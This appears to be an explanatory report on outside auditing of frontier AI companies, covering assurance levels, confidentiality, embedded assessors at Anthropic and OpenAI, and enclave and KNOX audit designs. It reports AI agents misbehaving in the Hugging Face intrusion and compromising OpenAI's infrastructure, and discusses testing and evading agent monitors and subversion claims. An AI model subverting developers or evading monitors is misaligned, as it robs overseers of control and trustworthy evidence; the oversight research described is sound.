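**AAL-2** audits provide moderate assurance. They take months at least and cover company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor has grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews with staff from several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and compares statistical patterns in models' outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An audit might cost $1 million or more.

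At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for years and has white-box access to all models, access to the training data and the authority to examine any system or decision. Auditors follow training runs, releases and internal messages about safety as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run. A very sophisticated deception could still succeed, for example if the company had compromised the monitoring.

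**AAL-4, very high assurance.** Verification is continuous, and the auditors assume the company may be doing everything it can to cheat. Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs and secure hardware that reports what it runs. They also make unannounced visits and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. They should be able to detect fairly small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the US and China.

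AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. In January, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. For now they recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion show how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor of a public product would have had no reason to examine research models that OpenAI never meant to release. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the late-May warning in an incident record or an interview, if the audit's sample happened to include the right team. An AAL-3 auditor following safety messages should have seen the warning when OpenAI's staff did, but could also have misjudged its importance, as some of the staff did.

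### Who would be harmed by disclosure?

"Confidential" covers information that needs protection for very different reasons, so it helps to sort it by whom disclosure would harm.

**The developer** could lose the value of its weights, architecture and training methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company using year-old methods needs about 2.8 times as much compute as one using the latest methods, so these secrets are worth a lot of money. Bucknall and colleagues also list less respectable reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding copyright claims over training data or having one version of a model tested while selling another. Exposure would harm the developer in these cases too, but that harm doesn't justify keeping the evidence from an assessor.

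**Third parties** include people whose personal data is in a training set and customers whose conversations are in the logs. They usually take no part in negotiations over access, and a developer can't waive their interests as it could its own. Privacy law may prevent the developer from sharing such data even with an assessor it trusts.

**The public** could suffer if hazardous information got out. This includes records of tests in which a model gave useful answers about pathogens, the exact settings of safety filters, and unfixed security weaknesses. Weights belong here as well as in the first group, because someone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards. Instructions for a weapon can't be recalled once they leak, so the harm is harder to remedy than the loss of a trade secret, for which a developer can in principle be compensated.

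**The assessor** has secrets too, above all its test questions. If a developer records them, they may end up in its next model's training data, even unintentionally, and lose their value as test questions, as some of SWE-bench Verified's problems did. When an assessor tests a proprietary model through the developer's own interface, every question passes through the developer's servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test rather than the fully secret one.

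Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. Let *P*<sub>D</sub> be what the developer wants to keep private and *R*<sub>A</sub> what the assessor needs from the developer. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

*P*<sub>D</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>A</sub> ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual if the developer also needs some of the assessor's private information (*P*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>D</sub> ≠ ∅). For instance, a developer might want to see the questions behind a damaging result so that it can reproduce and fix the failure. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements mostly neglect the assessor's side of the problem.

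The two sides may never agree on what should be private, but they can still look for evidence that tests the same claim and reveals less. Finding it would reduce the overlap between what an assessor must see and what is sensitive.

### Evidence for five typical claims

The table applies this approach to five claims a developer might make. The second column gives the minimum evidence needed to seriously test each claim, though that evidence is not always enough to prove it.

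| Claim | Least evidence that would test it | Whom disclosure would harm | Least revealing way to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot materially help a novice make a pathogen" | Tests of a version that does not refuse, before and after fine-tuning; ideally also a trial comparing novices with and without the model | The public (the answers) and the assessor (the questions) | The assessor works through a controlled interface, the developer does not record the questions, and only the conclusion becomes public |
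| "The weights are protected against theft" | A list of the people and programs that can reach the weights, access logs, and an attempted break-in by hired testers | The developer and the public (unfixed weaknesses) | The assessor reads the records on the developer's premises, takes no copies and never opens the weights |
| "We did not train on customers' conversations" | Records of where the data came from, and searches for distinctive conversations that the assessor planted earlier through test accounts | Customers and the developer (its data sources) | The developer's system runs the assessor's searches and returns only the number of matches |
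| "The model in use is the one you tested" | Version identifiers, and both models' answers to the same inputs | The developer, slightly (how often it changes the model) | Arbitrary identifiers that reveal nothing about the model, and a statistical comparison of the answers |
| "Our monitor read every agent session last month" | The number of sessions in the computing records and in the monitor's records, and the results of planted violations | Customers and the developer (what the sessions contain) | The assessor compares counts first, then reads a small random sample on site with names removed |

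Only the first claim requires an assessor to study the model in depth. The weights are probably the developer's most valuable secret, but the assessor can check how well they are protected without seeing them. Two numbers that don't match would be enough to refute the monitoring claim, and sharing them would expose almost nothing about customers.

The least revealing method also has limits. Bucknall and colleagues note that a search can find a known item in a dataset but is a poor way to discover harmful content nobody thought to look for. Planted conversations only test what happened to accounts like the assessor's. The developer could let the assessor search a different dataset from the one it trained on, so the search is only as reliable as the records showing that the two are the same. The pathogen claim also needs a definition of "materially", which access cannot provide.

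A signed statement reveals even less. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. METR learned something useful without seeing any of those results. It still had to take OpenAI's word, but a specific written statement is easier to hold against a company later than silence.

### The RUSI taskforce's proposals

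The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran workshops in late 2025 on how to give outsiders access without creating new security problems. The participants included developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists, and Google supported the project. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the results. They consider seven kinds of risk:

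1. Someone steals the model or trains a copy from its answers.
2. Someone learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one.
3. Someone tampers with the model.
4. Someone gets around its safeguards.
5. Someone exposes sensitive information by accident.
6. An attacker steals an assessor's login details.
7. An account stays open after the assessor's work has ended.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall. Reading the internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Queries are among the least risky types of access, but they still rate medium for theft because someone can train an imitation model on the answers. The developer's own evaluation results rate high for accidental exposure, since they may describe a model's known weaknesses. Hurel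 and colleagues call the ratings indicative and base them on published research, public incidents and expert opinion rather than on measured rates of leaks.

The proposed safeguards mostly come from ordinary cybersecurity. Before the work begins, the developer checks the assessor's staff and security, and the two agree on the scope of the work and how quickly the assessor must report a dangerous discovery. During the work, assessors get only the access they need and log in with physical security keys. They work in an environment that prevents them from exporting data, and do any fine-tuning in a sandbox. Afterwards, their accounts expire automatically and they destroy any data they still hold. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical measures, and both sides responsible for most of the rest. They also want the field to agree on common names for levels of access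 and to share information about security incidents.

Most of this is sensible and fairly cheap, but logging and reviewing assessors' sessions could conflict with their need for secrecy, because a full log contains the secret test questions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing the tests. One compromise would be to record who connected, when, and how much data left the system, but not what the assessor asked. This would catch a bulk export of data, but it might miss someone slowly collecting answers to train an imitation of the model. Secure hardware may eventually offer a better solution.

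### More access and the risk of leaks

Developers often argue that more access means more risk of leaks. Other things being equal, they are right, because every additional person, account and copy is another possible source of a leak. Even limited access can reveal more than a developer intends. For example, researchers have worked out details of a model's internal structure from the probabilities it returned. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

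However, few of the examples that Hurel and colleagues give for these risks involve assessors. US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets about its AI computing systems. OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have used large numbers of ordinary queries to copy its models. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone. The closest case to an assessor's leak is from 2023, when Meta gave copies of its LLaMA model's weights to approved outside researchers and the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. De facto white-box access would have let the researchers do much of the same work without copies, so the leak is a reason to avoid handing out weights but not a reason to refuse deep access.

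The lack of other cases is weak evidence that assessors are safe, because few assessors have had deep access to closed models and companies disclose few incidents. Even 30 engagements with deep access and no leak would be consistent with a true rate of about one leak in ten engagements, by the same rule of three that applies to safeguards.

Auditors may be better compared with a developer's own staff. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees could pose a greater risk than auditors of passing know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. But they are unsure whether developers could get outside auditors to follow security rules as reliably as employees without a legal framework to back those rules.

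How a developer grants access can matter more than how deep the access is. An assessor reading activations in a supervised room on the developer's premises may well pose a smaller risk than ten people sharing a password for black-box tests. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer grey-box access today, including fine-tuning, without significant security risk. Hurel and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a form of write access, which they consider the most dangerous type. This disagreement shrinks if the assessor fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer then deletes it, because no tampering can reach customers. Until the copy is deleted, though, it may be a capable model without safeguards, and someone has to guard it.

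If a trade secret leaks, the developer bears most of the loss, but if a shallow assessment misses a dangerous capability, much of the harm falls on other people. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to grant less access than the public would want. This reasoning does not apply to hazardous information, because leaking it would harm the public as well.

Hurel and colleagues concentrated on human attackers and human mistakes rather than misbehaving models. That was reasonable in May 2026, but the Hugging Face intrusion two months later exposed a gap in this approach. An assessor who tests hacking skills with the safeguards off runs the same risk as OpenAI did, probably with a smaller security team. Running the test on the developer's own servers does not remove the risk, because OpenAI ran its tests on its own servers. An access agreement for such tests should therefore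 cover what the model can reach as well as what the assessor can.

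## How do assessors work inside AI companies today?

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested a model and then left. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models before release. An embedded assessor, by contrast, works inside the developer's premises or systems for weeks or longer, and can ask for another document if the last one raises doubts.

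On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to taking in embedded assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* compares that phrase with what followed. Both companies had signed agreements by mid-November, on very different terms.

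### Reviews before embedding

When METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models in October 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read the full text and commented on what Anthropic had cut from the public version. In both cases Anthropic wrote the argument and METR reviewed it, much as a referee reviews a scientific paper.

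In February and March, METR did more of the investigating itself. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons towards an answer. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to a METR post reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In an exercise close to embedding, one METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, which METR describes in its *Updates*.

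### Two investigations at OpenAI

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards it relies on, but neither METR nor Redwood has verified the fixes.

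OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was released to the public on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. They had agreed to these terms but said they expected more transparency next time. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that the two groups never meant the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. That seems fair for a first attempt, since a detailed list of ways around a monitor would help people trying to evade it.

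In the same three weeks, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on its premises, from 29 to 31 July. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August, after their second draft noted that the data were incomplete. On the last visit they received a fuller set of transcripts.

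The material consisted of about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files. To read every transcript in six days, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using.

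OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, longer than the single week that Fortune reported, though almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven questions to answer. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

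The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The private report had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and the investigators included others as marked paraphrases. The public report opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which the investigators tell readers whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not mention. They stated that it had not.

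OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. In a footnote, they admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Few assessors would admit this, and the footnote is some of the best evidence available of how a company can influence a report without asking for anything.

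### METR's proposal and Anthropic's three tiers

On 28 July, METR published its ideas about investigating incidents in which AI agents misbehave. It wanted companies to log these incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that independent researchers would ideally run those investigations.

On 14 October METR proposed terms for outside assessments more generally, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. It said developers should let assessors interview staff in private, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes another METR recommendation from that month, that assessors running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.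 This would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

The July engagements help explain why METR would want these things. An engineer is less likely to volunteer bad news when a colleague from the company is in the room. The pilot's public summary described a monitoring system as it was three months earlier, and OpenAI had been expanding the system even during the test. Because the researchers could not disclose the redactions, readers can't tell whether the summary is nearly complete or missing a lot.

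A day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six make up more than a tenth of the organisation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

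Assessors still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because its assessors may also work for competitors, though Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

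Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR says its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

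So far only METR has these terms, the top tier of a planned three-tier system. Assessors in the middle tier will receive less information but will also be able to publish without approval and dispute redactions. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and in October it was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

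Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is surely that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's terms were therefore probably the result of bargaining, and a less well-known assessor might not have got them.

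### The dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still negotiating with its assessors, it fired three safety researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson said it fired them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC (2026) reported both accounts in October. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

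Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and some worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed his description, saying it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two accounts of the dismissals can both be true. An employee who tells an assessor more than the company has cleared may well break a rule on sensitive information, and may also provide information the assessment needs. These statements don't show whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. Either way, employees who saw the dismissals have reason to be careful with assessors, at least until OpenAI tells them clearly what they may discuss.

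### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI tied the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of September.

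**Apollo Research** has the most detailed terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

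Apollo will publish two reports that describe its methods and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or raises security or intellectual property concerns. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

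OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may question. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Under a further rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. Apollo calls such a statement an "attestation", a term that in computer security also means a signed report from a piece of hardware.

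Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitor's logs and publish it if it finds one. If Apollo isn't allowed to see the logs, it can ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI confirms the engineer's account, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers won't learn about the monitor.

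A rule like this has a good reason behind it, since an engineer may be mistaken and a careful assessor would look for corroboration anyway. But asking for the statement shows OpenAI what someone has told Apollo, and with a short list of approved contacts, OpenAI could often easily guess who. After the dismissals, an engineer might prefer not to mention the monitor at all.

**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, examine checkpoints and read the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not agreed on the test's scope.

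Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. It has access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both organizations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

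**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help fix undesired behaviour, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may be useful, but it isn't an audit in any ordinary sense.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack would have been an obvious place to look for the security warning that got lost before the Hugging Face intrusion. Mowshowitz adds that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

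The table compares the four engagements whose terms are best known.

| | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Hugging Face review at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Two, for three weeks | Three, for six days | Six, from October | Six, for four months |
| **Systems and records** | Internal code and documentation | Agents' transcripts and messages from a set period | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see, minus customer data, privileged material and architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
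| **Staff** | Some technical staff | Staff who answered questions and collected data | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Approved contacts; others only once OpenAI knows |
| **Redaction** | By OpenAI; the assessors could not independently disclose it | By OpenAI, of anything not public; the assessors state whether important cuts go unmentioned | By Anthropic, in categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | At OpenAI's request, for confidential material; Apollo may explain the effect |
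| **Publication** | A broad summary, by agreement | A full report, after OpenAI's redactions | METR decides | Two reports; staff remarks only if OpenAI or other evidence confirms them |

On the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, METR's work at Anthropic is probably closest to high assurance (AAL-3), but it falls short, if only because METR cannot examine the architecture. Apollo's work is nearer to moderate assurance (AAL-2).

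### Can the company shape the finding?

Mother Jones argues that an investigation of OpenAI is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) A company can shape a report even if every sentence in it is true, because it can choose the assessor, the period and the training run, assemble the data, approve the interviewees, redact the draft, and then decide whether to invite the same assessors again.

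The Hugging Face review's scope excluded the warning signs of late May and OpenAI's response to them. The investigators could therefore establish in great detail what the agents did in July, but not why the company had failed to stop them earlier, which is arguably what a regulator would most want to know.

Some evidence points the other way. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the survey framed them poorly. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access anyone has had. At OpenAI, the pilot's public summary disclosed real weaknesses, and the company supplied more data after complaints that it was incomplete.

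These cases suggest that companies influence what assessors examine much more than what they conclude. The May review may be a favourable case, though, because METR had Anthropic's written argument to criticise. An assessor can't criticise a training run that the company never showed it.

The companies mainly reply that they are protecting trade secrets, that they have to keep their systems secure, and that there are no settled norms to follow.

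AI companies reasonably worry that assessors could take trade secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information an assessor needs to judge a risk. But this is mainly an argument for keeping secrets from the public. METR's team at Anthropic can read a great deal that it can't publish, and its separation from the rest of METR limits where the knowledge can go. Trade secrets may justify closing off a model's architecture, but they are a weaker reason for vetting every conversation with an engineer.

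Security is a reasonable argument for controlling how assessors work, because attackers target assessors too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce this risk without choosing the assessors' questions. It can require assessors to work on company devices that stay on its premises, as OpenAI did in July.

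OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards for what assessors should see or how they should report it. Both are right, and some experimenting is sensible. But by 16 November OpenAI had METR's proposal, Anthropic's published terms and its own chief executive's promise to work from, so the lack of standards explains why the companies' agreements differ but not why OpenAI's are narrower. Korbak argues that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to drop quietly, while OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. The follow-up with Transluce and the unfinished talks with METR should help show who is right.

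### Reading a redacted report

Redactions can remove problems from a report, so when a report describes no failures, the reader needs to know what the assessor could examine and what the company could remove. The reader can take a reported failure seriously if the company had the chance to object, because a redaction can't easily add a problem.

According to the redaction statement on the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the investigators' conclusions. The statement does not cover material the investigators never saw or questions they were not allowed to ask. Readers can reasonably trust the account of how the agents cooperated in July, but the report does not establish that nothing similar happened in May or that OpenAI handled the warnings well.

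A report with no redactions can still rest on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February risk report. The report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, but gave the public only summaries of them. Nothing was redacted because the full evidence had never been in the document, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

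An assessor's silence is informative only if the assessor had the right to object. If METR publishes a report on Anthropic and doesn't object to the redactions, that is mildly reassuring, because METR could have objected. Readers can't infer anything from the lack of objections in the summary of the July pilot, because the researchers had no right to make any.

Where an assessor needs permission to publish, readers also have to allow for reports that never appear. If a company commissions ten narrow reviews, three find serious problems, and the company blocks two of those three, the public will see serious problems in one of eight reports (12.5%), when the real rate is three in ten (30%). Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this with its bottom tier, and SecureBio has already published one pilot review. A public register of every review a company commissions, including those it doesn't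 release, would let readers correct for this.

The newer agreements have had little time to produce reports. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but these continue a series it began in 2025. If Apollo's four months started with the announcement, they run until mid-March 2027. Its reports will show how often OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee had said, if Apollo uses its right to tell readers.

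## Can a model be checked without being shown to the assessor?

Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR's team because an assessor may also work for a competitor. But software can check some claims about a model and report the result without showing the model to anyone. Researchers have built such checks with secure hardware and with cryptographic proofs.

Both methods start with a fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint is a short string, often 256 bits long, that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing one weight produces an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A developer can therefore publish a model's fingerprint while keeping the model secret, but can't later pass off other weights as the ones it fingerprinted.

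### Testing a model inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. The machine's owner can start a program there but can't read or alter what it does, because the processor encrypts its memory. The hardware also holds a secret key that never leaves it. It uses this key to sign an attestation, a report that contains the fingerprint of the software it loaded and any data the software adds. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

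Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test a model that the assessor can't see with questions that the developer can't see. Their protocol works like this:

1. The assessor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The enclave starts from publicly known software, generates a fresh pair of encryption keys and publishes the public key with an attestation.
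3. The developer and the assessor check the attestation, which shows them that the key belongs to a genuine enclave running the expected software. The developer then sends its weights in a form that only the enclave can decrypt, and the assessor does the same with the test program and the questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, takes the fingerprints and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither a malicious test nor a malicious model can tamper with the fingerprints.
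5. The test program outputs a single result, such as a score. The enclave signs an attestation that ties this result to the fingerprints of the weights, the program and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

The enclave has no permanent storage, so neither side's secrets remain in it after it shuts down. This would solve the problem that kept the fully secret ARC-AGI puzzles away from OpenAI's o3, because the puzzles would never be readable on the developer's servers.

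Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They reduced each weight to 4 bits so the model would fit in the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They then compared the enclave with an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) running the same model at 16 bits.

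The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU, so a test with 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. Those tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the same kind of processor without an enclave.) A frontier developer could easily afford $5.80, and most of the delay came from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing. Large models are a harder problem, because a trillion 8-bit weights take up a terabyte, many times the memory of any one GPU, and when they wrote in 2025 the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 did not extend across several GPUs.

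The reduced model also scored lower on general-knowledge questions, answering 51.4% correctly compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The protocol lets a developer prove that a reduced model came from a particular original, and Schnabl and colleagues propose accepting the reduced model's audit as a valid approximation of the original's. Under a rule with a 55% threshold, that audit would have placed the original below the threshold, although its own score was above it.

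The enclave also requires people to trust the hardware's maker instead of the developer. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the secure hardware and ran the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose whose attestation to believe. That would make a score harder to forge, but it would also make the weights easier to steal, because a thief would only have to break the weakest system.

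Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on secure hardware, so it matters who hosts the machine. The developer has the most reason to forge a good score, and could tamper with a machine in its own data centre. If the assessor hosts the machine, the developer has to worry that its weights might be stolen. A cloud company is probably a better host than either, although the large cloud companies invest in frontier developers.

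### KNOX and agents that use tools

A score is often not enough to assess an agent, because an agent can do harm during the test, and a regulator may care more about what it did than whether it finished the task. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) therefore uses secure hardware to control and record an agent's actions. It is designed for the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before selling them. The Act does not specify the technology for these sandboxes.

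In KNOX, before the agent sees any outside material, a planning model reads the user's request and lists, in order, the tool calls that the task should need. The system turns this list into a policy manifest, which also covers the system calls (requests to the operating system) that those tools may make, the privacy law that applies and the conditions for stopping. A monitor then compares each of the agent's tool calls with the manifest and blocks any call whose tool, settings or place in the order differs from the plan.

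KNOX logs every action and every decision of the monitor in a chain of fingerprints:

*c*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*c*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *i* ‖ *m*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *H* is a hash function, *m*<sub>i</sub> is the fingerprint of entry *i*, and ‖ joins strings. Each *c* depends on the one before it, so changing, dropping or reordering an entry changes every later value. The hardware signs only the last value, together with a fingerprint of how the log branches when several agents share the work. Regulators in different countries can then check the whole log independently without seeing the weights. Such a log would be good evidence for a claim like "our monitor read every agent session last month", at least for the sessions that ran inside KNOX.

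Duddu and colleagues tested three open-weight models, each with 8 to 14 billion weights, as agents on Intel and Nvidia secure hardware. The agents' 333 tools were simulations that returned placeholder answers.

- **Tool calls.** The monitor blocked every attempt to depart from the planned calls.
- **System calls.** The monitor on its own stopped 74% of the forbidden calls, because it can't see what a tool does internally. Together with filters in the operating system, it stopped all of them.
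- **Privacy law.** Here a language model judges whether a disclosure is legal. It blocked all of the illegal disclosures by two agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of the legal ones.

The checking and logging added less than 1% to the running time. In earlier benchmarks that Duddu and colleagues cite, the overhead of the secure hardware itself was below 7%, which supports the view that Schnabl's prototype was slow mainly because it lacked a GPU.

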